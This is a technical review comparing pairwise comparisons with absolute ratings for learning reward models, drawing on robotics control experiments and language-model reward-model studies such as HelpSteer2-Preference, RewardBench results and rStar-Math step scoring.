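Scores become more useful when there are more items, because each score helps to place its item against all the others. With k items of similar quality, and every pair compared equally often, the condition becomes s² < 2(k − 1)/k × T/t. The factor 2(k − 1)/k is 1.5 for four answers to one prompt and approaches 2 as k grows.

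Measurements of T and t vary a lot. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) found that people took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. At these speeds, scoring two items is more efficient than comparing them only if s is below 0.63. However, the result comes from five people, and the correlation between raters was 30% lower for comparisons than for ratings, the opposite of what most of the other studies found.

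In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing was not significantly faster than scoring, though raters agreed with each other more when comparing. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. Long chatbot answers are probably more like captions than paintings here, since a person must read two answers to compare them but only one to score it. If T equals t, scores are more efficient for two items when s is below 1. Song and colleagues report that translators who only chose the better version cost about a third less than those who marked errors, but marking errors, the slower method, gives much more detail than a single score.

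Mechanical Turk workers finished the comparison version of the task much faster than the scoring version, but these times are for whole tasks. The comparison version showed the questions in pairs, so workers may have given fewer answers, and the difference in time per answer may have been smaller.

### When comparing beats scoring, in theory

Shah and colleagues worked out the condition for estimating the quality of k items from n labels. They assume normally distributed errors, with standard deviation σ for comparisons (the Thurstone model) and σc for scores. Every pair gets the same number of comparisons, or every item the same number of scores, and n is large. All true qualities lie between −B and B. The worst-case squared error per item, using the best possible method, is then

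- for scores: σc² k/n
- for comparisons: between bₗσ² k/n and bᵤσ² k/n

where the multipliers bₗ and bᵤ depend only on σ and B. Comparing is better if bᵤσ² < σc², and scoring is better if bₗσ² > σc². Between those limits the theory gives no answer.

As more labels are collected, both errors shrink in the same way, so which side of these limits a task falls on doesn't depend on the number of labels or items. A small trial can therefore inform a large project. In 2014, Shah and colleagues recommended collecting a few labels of each kind on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise before choosing between the two kinds.

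The limits are too far apart to settle most real cases. The 2014 paper gives bₗ = 0.0008κ and bᵤ = 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since κ is never above 1/4, bᵤ is at least 80 and bₗ is at most 0.0002. Even in the most favorable case, the theory guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and that scoring is better only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy as scores.

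The researchers also tested estimation on three of their tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three. They also gave a lower squared error than scores for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and city distances (0.17 against 0.33), while the errors for spelling were nearly equal (0.36 against 0.35). The distance result is doubtful because the estimates are identical in both papers, even though the later one cut the error rate of the distance scores from 46% to 20%. The later paper also reports a rank correlation of only 0.085 between the estimates from scores and the true distances, which is hard to reconcile with scores that order 80% of consecutive pairs correctly.

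### Sliders or choices for a robot

A slider lets a person show which of two items they prefer and how strongly. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* with videos of a robot serving a drink. Participants had to consider the choice of drink, the speed and three other features of the robot's movement. They answered either with a slider that ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or with a "soft choice" of the first video, the second or "about equal".

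Both studies compared sliders with soft choices. The first, with 18 participants, used random pairs of videos and also tested sliders on pairs that the system had picked to be informative. The second, with 14 participants, used only informative pairs. Each person answered ten questions per method, then watched the movement that the learned reward ranked highest and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their preferences.

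| Measure | Result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ten further answers | Slider better in both studies | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| Rating of the final movement, random pairs | Soft choice slightly higher | No |
| Rating of the final movement, informative pairs | Slider slightly higher | No |
| Ease of answering | Soft choice easier in both studies | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Expressiveness | Little difference | No |

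The slider gave a better model of the person's answers, but not clearly better robot behavior. In the main analysis, the ten further answers also came from sliders, which may have favored the model trained on sliders. The robot's final movement is closer to what a user cares about, but the task may have been too easy to show a difference in it. In the researchers' driving simulation with informative pairs, soft choices reached 97% of the best possible reward after 20 questions, and sliders reached 100%. That simulation assumed fairly careful users, with a slider error of 0.1, while the studies used 0.35, based on pilot trials with real people.

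### When attention varies

The calculations above assume that a near-even split between two items means they are about equally good. People may also split evenly because the difference is hard to see, for example when a fluent answer contains a subtle factual mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true reward gap by an attention factor β:

log-odds of A over B = η + β(R(A) − R(B))

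where R is the reward a careful judge would give, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the first answer shown. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, apart from the scale. If β varies between pairs, there may be no set of rewards that fits.

The test is to add up the log-odds around a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. A single reward function can reproduce the choices only if the sum is zero for every cycle. Xing gives an example in which it isn't, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. At one setting of the example, the numbers are:

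| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | People choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The majority is right about every pair. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the first two rows imply log-odds of 2.4 for A over C, but the observed value is 0.4. With equally many labels for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by their total share of wins. A gets 60% + 60% = 120%, while B gets 40% + 88% = 128%. The fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A, and more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

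Low attention also makes each label less informative. The information per label is β²p(1 − p), so halving β near an even split means collecting four times as many labels to learn the same amount. Xing shows that different combinations of reward, attention and default tendencies can produce exactly the same choices, so we can't tell from choices alone where attention is low. Scoring may not help, because a rater who misses a subtle mistake when comparing answers will probably also score that answer too high.

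The reversal depends on a tenfold difference in attention between pairs, and real data look much less extreme. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). After a correction for chance, fitting the votes to a single reward scale lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Varying attention could cause these cycles, but so could combining votes from different people and prompts, even if everyone paid full attention.

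## What have later tests in robotics and control found?

In control tests after the 2017 one, researchers mostly replaced raw totals with ratings on a short scale, such as 1 to 10 or bad to good. With that change, comparisons no longer have a clear lead in robotics. Ratings do better on some tasks and comparisons on others, and the loss function used with the ratings often matters more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

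### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered ratings, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a number for a cluster of similar states and actions) and comparisons between such clusters. They used six MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

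A program generated every label, computing most of them from the true reward and taking the demonstrations and corrections from expert agents trained on that reward. For each environment, it used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from 20 saved stages in the training of expert agents, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled behavior. The researchers built five such datasets and averaged results over five seeds. They fitted ratings by squared error and comparisons by the Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike the 2017 system, theirs trained the reward model once and held it fixed while the policy learned.

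Sorting the returns into ten equal-width bins removes differences of scale between tasks. Expert agents earn about 5,190 per episode in HalfCheetah and 330 in Swimmer. With raw totals, a prediction that is 10% off would produce roughly 250 times as much squared error in HalfCheetah as in Swimmer. On the rating scale, the targets run from 1 to 10 in both tasks, so a prediction within that range can be off by at most 9.

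Equal-width bins help much less with variation within a task. In the earlier example, the two shuffling segments had totals of 1 and 3, and the running segment had a total of 30. Ten equal bins between 1 and 30 are each 2.9 wide, so both shuffles get a rating of 1 and the run gets 10. If a model predicts 0 everywhere, the run still accounts for 98% of the squared error, and the labels no longer show which shuffle is better.

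Metz and colleagues report returns only in plots. They draw conclusions about the six types of feedback as a group and don't say how ratings did against comparisons in each environment. Comparisons were "matched or even surpassed by other types". Descriptions and comparisons of clusters generally did best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Some types of feedback matched the experts in three environments, but in Swimmer and Ant the policies fell well short of those trained on the true reward. These results are decent evidence against a general advantage for comparisons, but they don't show on which tasks ratings do better.

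Two side results do show a difference between comparisons and ratings. With fewer labels, performance held up relatively well with comparisons but dropped noticeably with ratings, although the researchers warn that they had computed the rating bins from the full dataset. In a preliminary trial on HalfCheetah, with four runs and labels for single steps, they replaced a single reward network with an ensemble. The policy trained on comparisons improved to match one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on ratings got worse. So a design choice unrelated to the labels can change the gap between the two methods.

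### Noise, and agreement with the true reward

Metz and colleagues also added noise to the labels. For ratings, they added an error drawn from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the two returns and flipped the label if their order changed, which happened most often when the returns were close. As the noise grew, both kinds of reward model agreed less with the true reward, and their agreement fell more than that of models trained on descriptions. The policies often still performed surprisingly well, and the noise hurt them less in Hopper and HalfCheetah than in Swimmer.

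This noise scheme assumes that a person compares two clips by scoring each and picking the higher score, but Shah and colleagues concluded otherwise from their experiments. The simulation therefore leaves out one possible advantage of comparisons, which is that people make fewer mistakes with them.

More surprisingly, the researchers found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward on held-out data was only weakly related to downstream performance. In Ant, policies were mediocre despite high correlations, while in Humanoid they came close to the experts despite low ones, particularly with demonstrations. This may be partly because the correlation covers only behavior like that in the dataset, and a policy in training moves on to other behavior, where a reward model can be badly wrong. A model that is inaccurate on average may also still steer the policy toward better behavior.

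### A smaller test with published scores

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the larger study's, gives the numbers that study lacks. It used as many ratings as comparisons in three grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, and in three classic control tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

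They did not fit ratings by squared error. Their model places cut points ψ along the scale of returns and gives a trajectory with predicted return R the rating k with probability

P(rating k) = σ(ψₖ − R) − σ(ψₖ₋₁ − R).

If the cut points are 1 and 3 and the predicted return is 2, a low rating has a probability of 27%, a middle rating 46% and a high rating 27%. Training raises the probability of the rating that was given. The cut points need not be evenly spaced, so going from a rating of 1 to a rating of 2 can cover a larger difference in return than going from 2 to 3.

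The table shows returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each score is the average of ten runs.

| Environment | Labels of each kind | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 64 | 59.2 | 41.1 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 64 | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Grid with a trap | 64 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Acrobot | 256 | 74.4 | 99.2 |
| CartPole | 256 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
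| LunarLander | 256 | 47.5 | 56.6 |

Comparisons lead in every grid and ratings in every control task. This may reflect the number of labels rather than the kind of task, since the grids had a quarter as many labels and Metz and colleagues had already found that comparisons work better when labels are scarce. The leads in the grids may also be unreliable. When Baur and colleagues repeated two of the grids with corrupted labels, the standard errors were 12 to 15 points, not far below the 18 to 21 points that separate the two columns.

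The policies again differed more than the rewards did. The researchers measured how far each learned reward in the grids was from the true one, using a distance unaffected by shifting or rescaling the reward. The distances for ratings and comparisons were within 0.03 of each other in all three grids. Rewards learned from ratings were slightly closer to the true reward in two of the grids, though ratings produced the worse policies.

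Training on both kinds of label beat training on either alone in four of the six environments, tied with ratings in CartPole and did worse than ratings in Acrobot. But the combined model had twice as many labels. When the researchers held the total number of labels fixed, a single well-chosen kind of feedback often did better than a mixture in the grids.

### Ratings as ordered classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already dropped squared error for a loss built on classes. A rater watches one segment and puts it in one of n classes, such as bad, neutral and good. The loss then takes five steps:

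1. Add up the predicted rewards over the segment, discounting later steps.
2. Rescale the sums so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result x.
3. Sort the segments by x and place class boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the rater put there. If the rater called 50 of 100 segments bad, the first boundary falls between the 50th and the 51st.
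4. Give each class, with lower boundary a and upper boundary b, the weight exp(−k(x − a)(x − b)), and divide by the sum of the weights to get a probability. The constant k reflects how reliable the labels are.
5. Take the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the rater chose.

Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, k is 30 and x is 0.6. The three probabilities are then 8%, 88% and 4%. The loss is 0.13 if the rater said neutral and 3.13 if the rater said good. Because of step 3, a harsh rater and a lenient one each get boundaries that fit how they rate.

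In simulation, White and colleagues compared this method with a comparison-based system from 2021 on Walker (1,000 labels) and Quadruped (2,000 labels), with ten runs each. Ratings did better with more classes in Walker, where they beat comparisons when there were five or six. In Quadruped, more classes made ratings worse, and they beat comparisons only with two or three. The researchers suspect this decline came from how they set the class thresholds, which they spaced evenly over the largest possible range of reward. Which method won therefore depended on the number of classes, which has to be chosen in advance, and nobody would know how to choose it for a new task.

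They also ran the only one of these control studies in which people gave both kinds of label. Twenty volunteers each spent 30 minutes rating clips of one of three robots and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven worked on Cheetah and seven on Swimmer, where the researchers could measure the outcome with the true reward. Six taught Hopper a backflip, which has no ready-made reward. Ratings did about as well as comparisons in Cheetah and as well or better in Swimmer. For the backflip, the researchers judged the best policy from ratings to be closer to what they wanted than the best policy from comparisons.

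People spent equal time on each method but gave 14.0 ratings a minute and only 8.7 comparisons, so the rating method had about 60% more labels to learn from. But participants had only two rating classes, which had worked less well than three to seven in an earlier trial by one of the researchers. Ratings show the clearest advantage when White and colleagues average only the three best participants, whom they selected after seeing the results. With seven people per robot and one run per method for each person, the safest reading is that the two methods performed about equally well.

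*Uni-RLHF* (2024) adopted the loss for a platform that collects feedback from people, and *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses rated segments to directly steer the policy away from badly rated behavior. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object that the class loss ignores the order of the ratings, so mistaking a 4 for a 1 is no worse than mistaking it for a 3. The example above suggests that order does affect the loss, because all the class probabilities depend on one number. For a segment rated good, the loss is 3.13 when x is 0.6 and 20.1 when x is 0.1.

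Wu and colleagues' experiment is still useful because it fits the same ratings in different ways. They used 2,000 synthetic ratings, two to six rating classes, six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (a standard set of simulated robots) and ten runs. One version used the class loss, one used squared error on the logarithm of the summed ratings, and one used both with learned weights. Using both usually worked best. Each loss alone did well in some cases, but not reliably. The experiment did not include comparisons, so it provides evidence only about how to use ratings.

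### Learning from the order of the ratings

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use ratings but train the reward model only to match their order. Their method, R4, draws one trajectory from each rating class, adds up each trajectory's predicted rewards and ranks the sums from 0 upward. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three trajectories are rated 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Each training update repeats this for 64 draws.

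Ordinary ranks are no use for training because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves every rank unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust the model. R4 instead uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the predicted returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

The researchers prove that, with error-free ratings and accurate ranks, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when every trajectory in a higher class has a higher predicted return than every trajectory in a lower one. The class loss asks for more. It pulls all the trajectories in a class toward a single value, though they may differ in quality, so even the true reward may fail to minimize it. (Both papers put that value at the middle of the class. Algebraically this is only roughly right for the inner classes, and for the top class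 the loss keeps falling until x reaches 1.)

R4 is a hybrid because it uses absolute labels with a relative loss. Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change the ranks, and neither does stretching the gaps between returns, at least for ordinary ranks. A Bradley–Terry model that correctly ordered every pair from different classes would satisfy the same condition.

Kharyal and colleagues first isolated the effect of the loss by comparing R4 with the class loss on identical ratings, using five seeds. R4 had the higher average return in all three tasks: −19.9 against −39.1 in Reacher, 9,212 against 8,486 in Inverted Double Pendulum, and 3,638 against 1,746 in HalfCheetah. Only the Reacher difference in final return is significant at the 5% level, but R4 learned significantly faster in the other two tasks.

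They then added three comparison-based systems and collected feedback during training. PEBBLE is a widely used baseline, SURF adds artificially varied data to it, and QPA selects behavior close to the current policy's for comparison. The table shows final returns averaged over five seeds, with synthetic labels.

| Task | R4 | Class loss | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
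| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 is ahead of all three comparison systems in every task, but some of the reported p-values are doubtful. For Walker walking, the paper reports p = 0.005 for R4 against QPA, but a t-test using its reported standard deviations and five runs per system gives p of about 0.4. The p-values for the area under the learning curve are consistent with five runs. By those, R4 is significantly ahead of all three in two tasks, Quadruped running and Humanoid standing.

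The two kinds of label also differed in how much information they carried. The simulated rater in Walker walking began with 16 classes and finished with 10. Most of the first 16 covered low returns, so the rater could tell one kind of shuffling from another, which equal-width bins cannot. A label from 16 equally common classes carries four bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips. However, the researchers counted a pair as one label, so the comparison systems saw twice as many clips. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips. Removing both made little difference in two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it, and giving the baselines R4's schedule did not help them.

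The accuracy of the learned rewards was only loosely related to performance, as Metz and colleagues also found. In Cheetah running, PEBBLE's reward ranked trajectories much more like the true reward than R4's did (0.88 versus 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet R4's policy earned 748 and PEBBLE's 464. Each method was scored on trajectories from its own training, so the two agreement scores are not strictly comparable.

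Eight people then rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both, using between 4 and 12 classes. Trained on 100 ratings per person, R4 averaged −27.7 in Reacher and 1,410 in Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for the class loss. The study shows that R4 works with real ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings work better than comparisons, because nobody compared pairs.

### Which environments favor which formulation

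| Task | Labels | Test | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grid worlds | Synthetic | Baur and colleagues | Comparisons |
| Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander | Synthetic | Baur and colleagues | Ratings |
| Walker | Synthetic | White and colleagues | Ratings, with five or six classes |
| Walker, walking | Synthetic | Kharyal and colleagues | R4, then comparisons, then the class loss |
| Quadruped | Synthetic | White and colleagues | Ratings, with two or three classes |
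| Quadruped, walking and running | Synthetic | Kharyal and colleagues | Ratings, with either loss |
| Cheetah, running | Synthetic | Kharyal and colleagues | R4, then comparisons, then the class loss |
| Cheetah | Human | White and colleagues | About equal |
| Swimmer | Human | White and colleagues | Ratings equal or better |

Quadruped is the only robot on which the class loss beat comparisons in two separate studies, and R4 also beat comparisons there. But both studies used synthetic labels and borrowed much of their setup from the same group's 2021 work on comparisons. On Walker, the class loss beat comparisons in the study that introduced it but did much worse than comparisons at walking in the later study, where R4 came out ahead. On Cheetah, whether ratings or comparisons do better depends on the loss used for the ratings.

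The 2017 robotics result still stands, because no test in the table fits unbounded totals by squared error, the method that did so badly then. But the later tests limit what one can infer from it. A bounded scale, learned cut points or a ranking loss each keeps a few huge totals from dominating the fit, and absolute labels are then competitive with comparisons.

Synthetic labels probably overstate how well ratings work, more than they do for comparisons. A program that rates by the true return applies the same standard every time, and researchers set its thresholds knowing the range of possible returns. In R4's tests they could even put the finest distinctions where an untrained robot would need them. A person seeing a robot for the first time doesn't know how good its best behavior will be. Kharyal and colleagues let their human raters extend the scale when they saw behavior worse than any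 before, but people still often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Simulated comparisons have a similar but smaller advantage, since a program can always pick the better of two nearly identical clips. The volunteers in the Cheetah study took more than twice as long to compare two clips as to rate one, mainly because the clips looked so alike.

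## Which works better for judging language-model answers?

For judging chatbot answers, comparisons and absolute scores work about equally well when people give each kind of label directly. Comparisons do modestly better in tests on steps of math solutions and on recorded speech, where researchers had only numerical scores and derived the comparisons from them. Those scores were a poor measure of absolute quality, but researchers could still use them to tell which of two items was better.

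### A matched comparison on chatbot answers

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference because they knew of no public data that allowed a fair test. They set three conditions for one:

- Both kinds of model learn from the same prompts and answers.
- People give ratings for the regression model and choices for the Bradley–Terry model, so that neither has to use converted labels.
- The labels are good enough for a difference to show.

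Several earlier datasets did not meet the last condition. Models trained on three of them scored no higher than 60% on a hard test of choosing between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. If both formulations score close to 50%, we can't tell which is better. A similar model trained on HelpSteer2, whose ratings the new choices complement, scored above 80%.

Most pairs had three to five annotators. After giving their ratings, annotators chose one of three strengths of preference in either direction, or "neither response is valid". The researchers left out a "tie" option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

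They coded the choices from −3 to 3, kept the three closest together for each pair, and rounded their average. They dropped the pair if those three choices spanned more than two points or if the rounded average was zero. For example, they would drop a pair with choices of −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the closest three span four points, and a pair with choices of −1, −1 and 1 because the average rounds to zero. The first rule removed about 10% of the data and the second about 22%, which left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training.

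The raw choices agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements most heavily (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Filtering raised this to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. The 0.878 overstates agreement on the choices because it leaves out the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which people find hardest to agree on. With those pairs included, agreement was 0.843.

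The choices also contained information that the ratings did not. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may not reflect a difference in quality, since the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

### The results by category

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one. A model gets a task right if it scores the better answer higher. The four categories are Chat (a good answer against a bad one), Chat-Hard (a great answer against a good one), Safety (refusing an unsafe request against complying with it) and Reasoning (correct against incorrect math and code). The overall score is the plain average of the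 four, so a different weighting could change which model wins.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

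Wang and colleagues conclude that the two formulations perform about equally well at their best, with regression scoring 93.0 and scaled Bradley–Terry 92.7.

The regular Bradley–Terry model seems stronger in Chat and Reasoning, and the regression model in Chat-Hard and Safety. Only the Chat and Chat-Hard results hold for all three Bradley–Terry losses, which all beat regression in Chat by less than a point and lose to it in Chat-Hard by between 0.7 and 5.7 points. In Safety, regression leads the regular version by about four points but ties with the margin version. In Reasoning, the regular version leads regression by about two points, but the scaled version leads by only 0.2 and the margin version trails by one. The gaps in Safety and Reasoning therefore reflect the regular loss more than comparisons in general. The training data contained no unsafe content, so the Safety scores measure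 how well each model extends what it learned from ordinary questions.

The training setups for the regression and Bradley–Terry models were similar but not identical. HelpSteer2 has ratings for two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, while the Bradley–Terry models trained on 6,766 filtered pairs. The regression models also made two passes through their data, while the Bradley–Terry models made only one because they overfit on a second.

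A gap of 0.3 points is also small compared with the effect of other decisions. For each model, the researchers tried three learning rates and tested several saved versions on RewardBench itself, then reported the best score. Data cleaning mattered more than the choice of formulation. Their best model scored 93.7 before a final adjustment of its weights. That score fell to 92.7 when they kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used all the annotations for each pair instead of the closest three.

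### Why scaling beat the margin

The margin and scaled losses both use the strength of each preference, but only the scaled loss beat regular Bradley–Terry. One way to see the difference is to ask how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart. This is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. For a predicted gap Δ and a preference strength m, the slopes have these sizes:

- regular: σ(−Δ)
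- margin: σ(m − Δ)
- scaled: m × σ(−Δ)

| Predicted gap | Annotators' choice | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 (right order) | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Slightly better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss still produces a large gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap. When the model is badly wrong, the margin loss produces almost the same gradient whether the annotators' preference was slight or strong. The scaled loss produces little gradient on most correctly ranked pairs, and when the model is badly wrong, it produces a gradient three times as large if annotators called one answer much better than if they called it slightly better.

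Wang and colleagues suggest that this also makes the scaled loss more robust to labeling errors. Annotators are more likely to misjudge which answer is better when the difference is slight, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight.

The paper concludes that whether annotators give comparisons or scores matters less than whether the loss uses everything they recorded. The regular loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred one answer over the other, which would explain why it does worse than regression. But the margin loss uses the strength of the preference and scores no higher than the regular loss, so how the loss uses it matters too.

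### Ratings first, comparisons second

The researchers got better results by using both kinds of label in sequence. They trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on choices between answers with a Bradley–Terry loss. The scaled version of this loss raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, the margin version left it at 93.0, and the regular version lowered it to 92.7. Moving the weights further in the same direction as the second stage had brought the score to 94.1, though the researchers searched for the best distance. Other researchers have trained on both losses at once.

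Training in the reverse order worked worse. A regression model that started from the scaled Bradley–Terry model scored 92.2, below one trained on ratings alone. This is probably because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point or scale of the rewards. The helpfulness targets ran from 0 to 4, but Bradley–Terry rewards could fall anywhere from about −35 to 5, so regression training started with huge errors.

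The arbitrary zero point also makes it hard to set a pass mark for the finished model's scores. On RewardBench answers, the model that scored 94.1 gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The regression model avoids this problem because a prediction of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for every prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the second stage needed real choices by replacing them with pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from.

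They also trained chatbots on each set of pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They tested the chatbots on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to another model's, and MT-Bench gives an average score out of 10.

| Training pairs | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
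|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| Converted from ratings | 47.7 | 32.6 | 8.61 |
| Chosen by people | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 |

People's choices gave better results than converted ratings on all three benchmarks, though neither set improved the starting model on Arena Hard. This is good evidence that asking people to compare answers helps, at least when the loss needs pairs. It doesn't show which formulation trains better chatbots, because the researchers didn't train a chatbot with either the regression model that scored 93.0 or the Bradley–Terry model that scored 92.7.

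### What has replaced the 2024 ranking

The model that scored 94.1 ranked first among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on October 1, 2024. That rank is now mainly of historical interest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination (test material appearing in training data). That average uses newer reward-model benchmarks instead: RMB and the human-preference and correctness parts of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations).

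| Model | RewardBench | Average of the newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (regression) | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (Bradley–Terry) | 81.7 | 64.3 |

The Nemotron regression model scores ten points higher than the DeepSeek Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench but one point lower on the newer tests. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table which formulation is better. The results do show that a high RewardBench score guarantees little about performance on other tests.

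Contamination is less of a problem for the matched comparison, because both sides used the same base model and drew on the same prompts. Wang and colleagues later learned that 42 of their prompts shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Removing those prompts lowered the 93.7 model's score to 93.3. The 0.4-point drop is small, but larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley–Terry.

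### Steps in a math solution

*rStar-Math* (Guan et al., 2025) trained on pairs even though it had a numerical score for every solution step. It solves math problems with small language models and a tree search. At each step, a language model proposes several ways to continue, and the search follows the promising ones to a final answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. The search adds this reward to the total for each step that led to the answer. A step's Q-value is its total divided by the number of times the search visited it. For example, a step that led to seven correct answers and three wrong ones has a Q-value of 0.4.

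These Q-values are noisy because the search usually made only 16 attempts per problem and visited many steps just a few times. If a step leads to a correct answer half the time, its true value is 0, but after four visits its Q-value has a standard deviation of 0.5, a quarter of the range from −1 to 1. The researchers argue that Q-values can separate good steps from bad ones but can't rank the good steps precisely.

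They therefore used the Q-values only to choose pairs. For each step, they took the two candidates with the highest Q-values and the two with the lowest, requiring the high ones to lead to a correct final answer and the low ones to a wrong one. This gave four pairs per step, on which they trained a model with a regular Bradley–Terry loss. For comparison, they trained another model to predict the Q-values with a squared-error loss, using data from the same problems and final round. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each model guided the search.

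| Benchmark | Squared error on Q-values | Bradley–Terry on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

Pairs do better on all seven benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average. These benchmarks count problems solved, so unlike RewardBench, they measure downstream performance. But some of the gaps amount to very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point lead there is a single problem.

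Choosing the steps with the highest and lowest Q-values and checking the final answers also removes the middling steps, whose Q-values are the hardest to interpret. Guan and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained the regression model on the same selected steps or on all of them. If they used all of them, some of the gain may come from cleaner data rather than from pairs. Training a regression model on only the selected steps, using squared error and targets of 1 and −1, would have separated the two explanations.

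A third model learned from pairs of whole solutions instead of single steps, and chose the best of several finished answers. It solved 82.6% of the MATH problems and 26.7% of AIME 2024, far fewer than the regression model that scored steps. So scoring each step, and the search this allows, mattered much more here than the choice between training on pairs and training with squared error.

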